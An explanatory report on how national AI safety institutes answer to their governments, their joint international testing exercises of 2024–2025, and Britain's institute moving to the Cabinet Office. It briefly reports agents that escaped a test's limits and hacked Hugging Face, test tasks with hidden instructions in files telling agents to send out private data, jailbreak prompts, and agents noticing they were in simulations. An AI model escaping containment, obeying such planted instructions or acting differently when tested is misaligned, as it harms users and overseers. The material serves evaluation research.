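# Whom national AI safety institutes answer to, and how that affects their part in international AI testing

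## What the institutes are, whom they answer to and what they promised

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Official names vary. Britain has an AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the United States a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the European Commission an AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law. Ten such bodies founded an international network in November 2024 to test models together and agree on methods. The members cannot give each other orders. Each answers to a ministry, an agency or a head of government at home, which may want different things from it than the other members do.

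### What an institute does

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments followed. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), developers had until then briefed officials on the risks of their own models. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models.

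*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, wrote guidelines and protocols for others to follow, and connected governments with companies and scientists. Model evaluations were central to all of this work.

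An evaluation is an experiment on a model. Officials might want to know, for example, whether a new model could help someone with little training break into a company's computers. Evaluators first specify the kind of break-in, who would attempt it and how much help they would have. They then pick a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) or build their own test, such as a practice network with known weaknesses. They give the model tools and a goal and let it try many times, since its behaviour varies from run to run. Much of the work is capability elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails with a bare instruction may succeed with a better one or with more attempts, so a careless test can make it seem safer than it is. Finally, the evaluators read the logs to check whether failures came from a fault in the test rather than a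 limit of the model.

The same steps make up the first guidance document that the network's members completed together, in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, elicitation, logging and debugging. It also covers the settings that make two evaluations comparable, such as the conditions under which the model generates its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Governments need to agree on these settings because two institutes can test the same model competently and still get different figures if their settings differ.

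Some questions about testing have no settled answer yet. The Singaporean institute has written on how to test a whole AI system, meaning the model and the software around it. Such a test has to resemble real use, and its scoring may combine fixed rules, another language model and human judges. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but hold back material such as chemical-weapons data sets, which could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. The French institute advises evaluators who are short of time to ask first what decision the result will inform.

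Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale, but testing it before release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, requires the developer to give them access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that only legislation could change this. The institute relies on voluntary agreements, which have given it early access to many models but not all. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had allowed no organisation outside the United States to use its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

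The AI Office is the exception because it can exercise legal powers under the EU's AI Act. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank survey, found that it was the only one of six institutes with regulatory powers. CFG thought that being both a regulator and a safety institute might make it harder for the Office to win companies' trust. Some developers told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, which is anecdotal but plausible. But an institute that cannot demand access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, whatever its minister wants, and IAPS reports the criticism that institutes' closeness to industry may affect their impartiality.

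### What the members promised

Two texts contain the shared promises. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union issued one of them, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

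The leaders "affirm" the importance of international coordination and "commend" the work of creating institutes, neither of which obliges anyone to do anything. On methods, they express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding, "including by endeavouring to promote" compatible techniques. Those steps "may include" sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring incidents, exchanging evaluations "where appropriate" or creating them jointly, and setting up shared technical resources. The leaders also "intend to coordinate" their efforts and report progress. They mention the network only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition".

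The Statement is an annex to a broader political text, the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the Declaration, the participants "support" efforts to create or expand institutes and "strive to promote" cooperation between them. The UK government said in a press release the same day that the agreement "has committed nations to work together" to launch a network, which is a stronger commitment than any in the Statement.

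Six months later, on 21 November 2024, the members met in San Francisco and launched the network with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). Eight of the ten countries that had signed in Seoul took part through their institutes and offices, and the European Commission took part for the EU. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, were not among the founders, while Kenya was a founder although it had not signed in Seoul.

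The members "intend to prioritize" their efforts in four areas. In research, they "plan" to advance the study of risks and capabilities and to share the most relevant results. In testing, they "plan to work towards building common best practices", and this work "may include" joint testing exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations. They also plan to "facilitate shared approaches" to matters such as interpreting tests, and to "actively engage" countries at all levels of development by sharing information and technical tools. Each of the four plans is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

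Neither text is legally binding. Both are declarations of intention, with no budget, no deadlines and no sanction for a member that stays away or withholds its results. Such loose terms may have been necessary to get ten members to join barely a year after the first institute opened. They still allowed joint work, such as the guidance of 2026, but they leave each member to decide what is "appropriate".

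The promises also came from different people. Political leaders issued the Seoul Statement, while the heads of the institutes and offices backed the Mission Statement and undertook to act "in line with our mandates". An institute's head can promise only what the institute's superiors allow, and those superiors can later change the mandate without breaking any promise to the other members. The group's later change of name and focus, which the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* in December 2025, did not change this.

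### The reporting line

An institute's reporting line is the chain of officials and ministers who can instruct it, fund it, appoint its head and hold it to account. The chain is short for UK AISI, whose two directors wrote directly to the prime minister in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). It is longer in Singapore, which placed its institute in a university research centre.

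The chain can affect an institute's contribution to shared work through five channels.

- Money: the government sets the budget, and with it the number of staff and tests. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
- Appointment of the head: whoever picks the leadership can pick people who favour or distrust foreign partnerships. A senior British example, though not the top post, is in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), where the department announced the new post of a woman who had also been the Prime Minister's own adviser on AI.
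- Mandate: superiors decide which subjects and tasks are the institute's business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like UK AISI to help build up Britain's commercial testing industry, and they acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen its remit.
- Permission to share or publish: a superior can order a finding out into the open or keep it in a drawer. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish its directors' letter to him.
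- Authority to commit the government abroad: an institute can agree on a method with its counterparts, but promises between states belong to ministers. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) records an agreement between the two governments, under which their institutes will cooperate.

A government can use these channels to support and restrict an institute at the same time, for instance by raising its budget while forbidding it to share results. Closeness to government can therefore have mixed effects, since an institute placed near the head of government may get money and foreign agreements quickly but also face closer control over what it releases.

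### What counts as delivery

Delivery means what a member does towards the shared goals, as distinct from what it has said it will do. The grades of delivery below are ordered by how much a member has to give up, from least to most.

1. Attending meetings. The American institute, then called CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, as NIST, the American standards agency, reports.
2. Publishing work on the shared themes, as the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes did with their essays on evaluation.
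3. Adopting common methods or tools. Several national institutes use Inspect, the open-source testing software that UK AISI built.
4. Running tests in a joint exercise, in which several members try the same model or agent with an agreed method and compare results.
5. Sharing findings that are not public. Britain and Canada plan to do this in their renewed partnership, through the intelligence channels of the Five Eyes alliance where reports are sensitive.
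6. Sharing access to an unreleased model, so that another member's staff can test it themselves.

The grades are not ordered by usefulness. A good testing method that ten institutes use routinely may well do more for safety than a single shared examination of one model. But the lower grades take little effort, and a member can attend every meeting for years while contributing very little.

The members promised nothing at the top of the scale. The Seoul signatories mentioned sharing "information about models" and the San Francisco founders mentioned sharing results, but neither group mentioned sharing the models themselves. An institute could not offer this alone, since the developer would have to agree and a government might object. In September 2026, according to press reports cited by The Indian Express, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers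 until a US review was complete. A member that never reaches the sixth grade has therefore not broken a promise, and the cause may lie outside its own reporting line.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

If an institute contributes less after moving to a new ministry, the move may be the cause, but governments seldom move an institute on its own, so other changes could also explain it. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Burnham abolished Britain's science ministry and appointed an AI minister on his first day in office in July 2026, and UK AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office was part of that reorganisation. If the British contribution has changed since, the reason could be a new Prime Minister with his own priorities, a new minister or the larger budget. The upheaval itself may also matter. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that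 civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

Differences in money and staff make countries harder to compare. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the American institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. An institute with so much less to spend will probably run fewer tests, whichever minister it answers to. It is a little easier to compare the American institute with its earlier self, because CFG gave the same figure of $10 million for 2024/25, under the previous administration. Two figures are thin evidence, but they suggest that money does not explain a change in what the institute has delivered since then.

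A documented instruction is much better evidence that a reporting line mattered than two events happening at about the same time. If a minister orders an institute to publish a result or stay out of a joint test, and the institute complies, the reporting line has mattered. Without such a record, the best available comparison is with a member whose government changed while its institute stayed in the same part of government, but even that doesn't account for differences in budget and in developers' willingness to cooperate.

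### The ten members

Britain's entry in the table below follows the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a July 2026 fact sheet that assigns the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) instead names the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses core Cabinet Office functions. The institute's website still named the abolished science ministry.

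The other hosts, except Canada's, come from think-tank publications from 2024 and may be out of date. Canada's entry is an inference from the fact that its innovation ministry posted the founding text of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and that Minister Solomon convened fellow ministers on AI safety in September 2026. A dash means that neither the founding texts nor the 2024 surveys settle the point.

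| Member | Host body | Responsible minister or authority | Legal powers over developers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No substantial detail announced by 2024 | — | — | CFG, 2024 |
| Canada | Probably the innovation ministry | Probably Minister Solomon | — | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024; Cabinet Office, 2026 |
| European Commission | Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act | CFG and Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024 |
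| France | Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE, for the AI Evaluation Center of 2024 | — | None | CFG, 2024 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | None | CFG, 2024; IAPS |
| Kenya | — | — | — | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 (membership only) |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Info-communications Media Development Authority | None | CFG and Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024 |
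| South Korea | No substantial detail announced by 2024 | — | — | CFG, 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | None to compel access | UK government, The Indian Express and Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026 |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Department of Commerce, the agency's parent | None | CFG, 2024; IAPS |

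## What the International Network has delivered since 2024

The network's main output is three joint testing exercises, which its members published in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recorded what every member did in them and found no later joint exercise up to October 2026 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Since the third exercise, the members have met in San Diego and Seoul and completed a guidance document.

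The organisers wanted to find out whether several institutes testing the same model would get the same answer and, if not, what had gone wrong. They were not trying to establish whether any particular model was safe. The models they named are also old by now, so the scores matter less than the problems with the testing methods.

### The pilot of November 2024

Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first exercise in the weeks before the founding meeting in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a deliberately modest trial. All three teams tested Llama-3.1 405B on two public benchmarks, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Anyone could download the model, so no developer had to grant access. The American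 team also ran MMMLU, which tests a model in fourteen languages. The teams knew that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy for a model of this size, but that hardly mattered for a rehearsal. They met every week, wrote down their settings and tried two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Moonshot, which Singapore also used in the later exercises.

The teams' scores differed even on the school maths test, though each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could produce before the software cut it off. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score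 rose to 96.2%.

The teams deliberately used different methods on the reading test. The Americans had the model reason before answering and spent time refining detailed instructions. They scored 82.7 out of 100, on a scale that penalises both wrong and missing answers. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and scored 77.5, while Britain gave basic instructions with no examples and scored 73.3. All three figures are valid, because the right amount of effort depends on what the tester wants to know. But a minister who saw only the British figure could form a quite different view of the model from one who saw only the American figure.

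In the language test, the model scored highest in English and much lower in Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had written its worked examples in English for all fourteen languages, which may have lowered the other scores. The wider membership discussed the results and concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, an idea taken up in the next exercise.

### Ten languages, February 2025

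In the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led a strand on languages, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The members released a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the language strand.

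The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, among them Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts and used a third model to grade the responses. Speakers of each language at the institutes then graded the same responses. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

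Human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, at around 50% for at least one of the models in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other, which is a reason not to assume that safeguards are always best in English.

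Automated grading was less reliable than the testers wanted. The grading model disagreed with the human graders in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and the highest rates were 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common reason was that the grading model often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute that relied only on such a grader would probably overrate the safety of the model being tested.

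The human grading also had problems. Canada's team translated its prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test for copyright infringement, but it used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. Many languages had few graders, and the reported results come from a single run per language. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally. That would make the tests more realistic, but harder to present as the same test in two countries.

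In the cybersecurity strand, Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and on an internal benchmark supplied by France. Japan and South Korea translated the material. With ten attempts at each task, Britain collected 800 samples on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, which saved work afterwards, according to the summary. For the cyber tests, the summary gives only the sample counts and lessons about procedure, not the scores.

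### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise dealt with agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as e-mail or a web browser. The members published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It was the network's largest exercise up to then. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity.

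*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in Singapore's strand. In some, the user asks for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send out private data. The rest are innocent requests that are risky to carry out as given, such as posting a set of tweets when one contains a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move. The members translated the 156 English tasks and the tools into eight other languages.

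The larger of the two models passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and 46% on average. The smaller one averaged 23%. These rates are far below those of the February exercise, which suggests that models are harder to keep safe when they act than when they only talk, although the comparison is rough because the models and subjects were different. The pass rate also measures competence as well as safety. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request, and in the tasks with a trap it also failed if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a lack of competence, and a more capable model might be either safer or more dangerous.

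Automated grading appears to have got worse as the tests became more realistic. Of the two grading models used this time, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The largest gaps were mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient, and in one task they classed a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. If this holds more generally, institutes will need people to check the results of agent tests in many languages.

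Other faults were specific to agents. Sometimes a name was translated in the task but not in the tool, which made the tool fail. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, at least seven times in English. Each language had 156 tasks, run only once, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the European AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a much easier set of 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference, and most settings had little effect. Letting the agents produce twice as much text brought almost no additional successes, and ten attempts at a task gave hardly more certainty than five.

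The UK AI Security Institute's web summary, *International joint testing exercise*, adds that the two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their true success rates may be higher. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when the testers raised the randomness of its output and that Model F was hardly affected, but the summary reverses the two models. The error is probably in the summary, because the full report repeats the finding in several places with supporting analysis. Outsiders can't check this by running the same test because the report identifies the models only by letter.

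### Who took part

The table is based on the members' own reports of who took part and what they did, and on the coding by Adan and colleagues. "Ran tests" includes members that repeated or varied the main test on their own systems. The pilot's report mentions "input" from other members but does not name them.

| Member | First exercise, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
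|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests |
| United States | Led, ran tests | Input and analysis on cybersecurity only | Absent |
| Japan | Not named | Led, ran tests | Translated, graded |
| Australia | Not named | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not named | Supplied a benchmark, graded | Supplied tasks, ran tests |
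| South Korea | Not named | Translated, graded | Ran tests |
| European Commission | Not named | Input and analysis on cybersecurity | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not named | Translated, graded | Translated, graded |
| Kenya | Not named | Graded | Supplied tasks, translated, graded |

Two official accounts differ slightly from the reports. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader of the July exercise, but Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain. The Japan AI Safety Institute mentions ten countries on its web page linking to the second and third reports, but the title pages of both reports list nine participants and omit the United States.

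Eight of the ten members ran a model at least once. Canada and Kenya did not, and since Canada is a rich country, lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Kenya still contributed to the third exercise by writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents cannot show whether Canada and Kenya chose this role or had no alternative. They also warn that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members.

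These exercises show no obvious link between an institute's host and its part in the testing. Singapore's institute is in a university research centre, UK AISI was then in the science ministry, and the AI Office is part of a regulator, yet all three ran tests. The exercises took place before UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, so they are only a baseline for judging that move.

### Whether the United States withdrew

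Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that its coordinating function is "increasingly nominal" as a result. Rost cites no source for the first statement but cites one for a similar statement a little later. The network's own documents support part of the claim.

American involvement in the tests shrank from joint leadership in November 2024 to comments on one strand in February 2025 and nothing in July 2025. The third report does not include the United States in its list of countries or its division of work. The only American element is the testers' software for Cybench, an implementation that the American institute had published.

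The United States did not leave the network. Its institute hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and the UK government named the country as a member in its announcement afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute did the same after the Seoul meeting in July 2026. None of the network's documents announces a withdrawal. The founding texts do not commit members to joint tests, which they mention only as something the members' work "may include".

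The record therefore fits a narrower claim, that the United States stopped taking part in joint tests while remaining a member. Even this claim rests on one missed exercise, and with no later exercise to go by, the record doesn't show whether the absence was a settled policy. The timing suggests that the change of administration may have played a part. It came in January 2025, between the first and second exercises, while the institute stayed inside the same standards agency, so comparing the two exercises comes close to isolating the effect of new superiors. However, the network's papers contain no instruction to stay away.

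Rost also notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement in Paris in February 2025. Britain then led half of the next exercise, so we can infer little about a country's willingness to test from its refusal to sign political texts. Nine members ran their largest exercise without the United States, which counts against Rost's description of the network as "nominal". The long gap since July 2025 is better evidence for Rost's view, but it applies to all ten members.

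### San Diego and the new name

The network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. On 9 December the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The official explanation was a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

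The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, so the change may have suited their governments, although no document gives this as the reason. The new name describes the joint work more accurately, since the report on the 2024 pilot had already stated that the pilot's aim was to explore questions of method and not to produce "safety-oriented results". The change matters little if the testing programme is intact, but no joint test has followed it, and the public record doesn't show whether the members dropped the programme or are still preparing the next exercise.

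Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The announcement describes the role as helping to shape the members' work on rigorous measurement. The announcement mentions no budget and no power to assign tests or demand results, so the coordinator presumably has to persuade the other members, as the leaders of the earlier exercises did.

### The guidance completed for Seoul

The next meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, with companies and civil society organisations present. The network completed its first best practice document at the same time. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not build. The members intended the document to complement existing guidance, above all NIST's AI 800-2.

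The AI Security Institute summarises the advice as setting clear objectives, keeping settings comparable, drawing out what the model can do and keeping good logs. The joint exercises had run into trouble on nearly every point. Different settings produced the gap on the school maths, different amounts of effort produced the gap on the reading test, and a faulty environment may have lowered the agents' scores in 2025. An evaluator who followed the advice would catch most of these errors, or at least leave a record that would let someone else catch them.

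The essays by the Singaporean, French and Canadian institutes deal with questions that the members left open. Singapore's recommends measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result. France's recommends starting with a light test and going deeper only if it finds something. Canada's deals with how much an evaluator should publish, which is the most awkward question for the network because institutes can compare results only if they disclose how they got them. A year after the exercise on agents, its lessons had not yet become a common standard. The members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

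### What the members found easy to share

The members have made more progress on common methods than on their other founding promises. They went from three teams with three sets of instructions in 2024 to an agreed set-up in 2025 and written guidance in 2026. There are also signs that the work is being used beyond the exercises. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart ran their own test on agents that leak data in everyday use because of what they saw in the third exercise. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the language exercise as evidence of weak safeguards outside English. Neither example shows that members have changed how they test models at home, which would be the more important result.

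The network's record on sharing results is mixed. The members published their joint findings, including the embarrassing ones. But the exercise reports contain no findings from any institute's domestic evaluations, although the founders had also mentioned sharing those. The models in the third exercise were also anonymous, which limits how a regulator or buyer could use the results.

The members never promised shared access to unreleased models, and there is no sign that it has happened. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. The third included closed models, whose files are kept private by their developers, but nothing in its report suggests that any were unreleased at the time.

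Members could easily share language skills, test questions, software and the task of reading transcripts. Each had something the others lacked, the work was fairly cheap, and nobody had to reveal a secret or ask a company for permission. France went somewhat further by giving Britain a cyber benchmark it had built for its own use.

Agreeing on grades was much harder, even with detailed instructions, because people differ on what counts as helping a criminal. Relatively few members ran the models, although more did so in July 2025 than before.

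The hardest step may be applying these methods to the tests that governments care about most. In the pilot, the three teams found out why their scores differed by exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together. They could do so freely because the model was open and the questions were school maths. When an institute tests an unreleased model's ability to attack computer networks, its agreement with the developer or an order from its government may prevent it from showing the transcripts to anyone abroad. Two such institutes could follow the same guidance, get different scores and have no way of finding out why.

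## The United Kingdom's move from a science ministry to the Cabinet Office

Britain helped lead all three joint exercises while its institute was part of a science ministry. In July 2026 Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. The move could affect the network's other members because Britain coordinates the network, and the institute's staff could end up spending their time on the prime minister's projects.

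### From taskforce to institute

The institute had the prime minister's attention from the beginning. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. The government first formed a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced at Bletchley Park that November.

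Formally, though, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created earlier the same year. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, ran the department and presented DSIT's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute therefore reported to a member of the Cabinet, and through her to the prime minister.

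No law established the institute, so ministers could reshape it as they liked. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary when Labour took office in 2024, planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. No such law followed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd made the same argument in the House of Lords that October, also according to Parallel Parliament.

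Kyle needed only a speech to change the institute's name and focus. On 14 February 2025 he told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described its staff as scientists, not politicians, working on the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and the loss of human control. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and two excluded subjects.

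However, Kyle was right as far as the network is concerned, since Britain led the joint cybersecurity tests both before and after his speech. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of AI in defence and national security. But the AI Security Institute's later work went beyond these areas. In June 2026, for instance, it released a test in five languages of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

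Kyle redirected the institute without asking Parliament, but he still answered to Parliament for it. Ten days after the speech, he explained the change in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, *Letter AI Security Institute*. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and promised to keep both Houses informed of the institute's work.

### The institute's place since July 2026

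Burnham's government announced the transfer on 22 July 2026. In its fact sheet, the government made the Cabinet Office responsible for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute. It also described a new body, the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC). The OPMC contains 10 Downing Street, a new branch called No.10 North and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and the Cabinet. It also includes the AI Taskforce, which is to drive the government's overall AI strategy.

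The institute most likely sits alongside the prime minister's own office, the OPMC, rather than inside it. The fact sheet lists the institute among the responsibilities that move to the Cabinet Office, and names only the Taskforce as part of the OPMC. When a peer asked what would happen to the institute after the break-up of DSIT, a minister answered by praising "the elevation of AI" to the OPMC, according to Computer Weekly, which could suggest that the institute is moving there too.

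Two ministers, Kanishka Narayan and Louise Haigh, rank between the institute's directors and Burnham. Narayan is the AI minister and attends Cabinet. Raconteur reports that he holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Haigh heads the Cabinet Office. According to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*, she also leads No.10 North, in Manchester, and holds a title often given to one of a prime minister's closest deputies. The fact sheet does not specify which of them has the final say over the institute.

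This chain is not obviously shorter than the old one. Narayan was already AI minister before July, as a junior minister in DSIT under the technology secretary, who sat in Cabinet. Burnham abolished the technology secretary's post, so the institute now answers to a minister who attends Cabinet and works only on AI, rather than to a Cabinet minister with a whole department. That may well be an improvement, but it is a smaller change than "moved to the centre of government" suggests.

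Before the move, the institute also had a link to the prime minister through Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer while she advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, on AI. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would give up both full-time roles at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She can still take the institute's findings to the people who write AI strategy, but she no longer advises the prime minister. The government had not named her successor when it announced the change.

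The institute's budget is hard to establish. The Associated Press's comparison with the American institute implies about $80 million a year, before the extra £120 million of October 2026. In November the Treasury's Budget added £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the institute. It is also unclear whether the £500 million includes the £120 million.

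The transfer did not give the institute the power to demand models from developers. After the White House's request in September, the institute went 17 days without early access to new American models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

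### What supporters and critics expected

Supporters of the new arrangement expected AI to get more attention in government. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the minister's "direct access to cabinet decisions" in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. He hoped it would speed up national infrastructure and help British companies compete, which are reasonable hopes for a cloud company but have little to do with safety testing. He also warned in the same interview that any restructuring brings friction. In September, seven weeks after he decided to give Narayan a cabinet seat, Burnham told the Commons that the move had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

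The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls the break-up a mistake. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds because they require new computer systems and aligned salaries, and they reduce productivity while staff work out who is responsible for what. DSIT had already been through this process and had begun to work well, so in her view Burnham should have backed it instead of making three other departments start again. She also points out that the AI minister now divides his time between two departments, neither of which contains the government's digital service.

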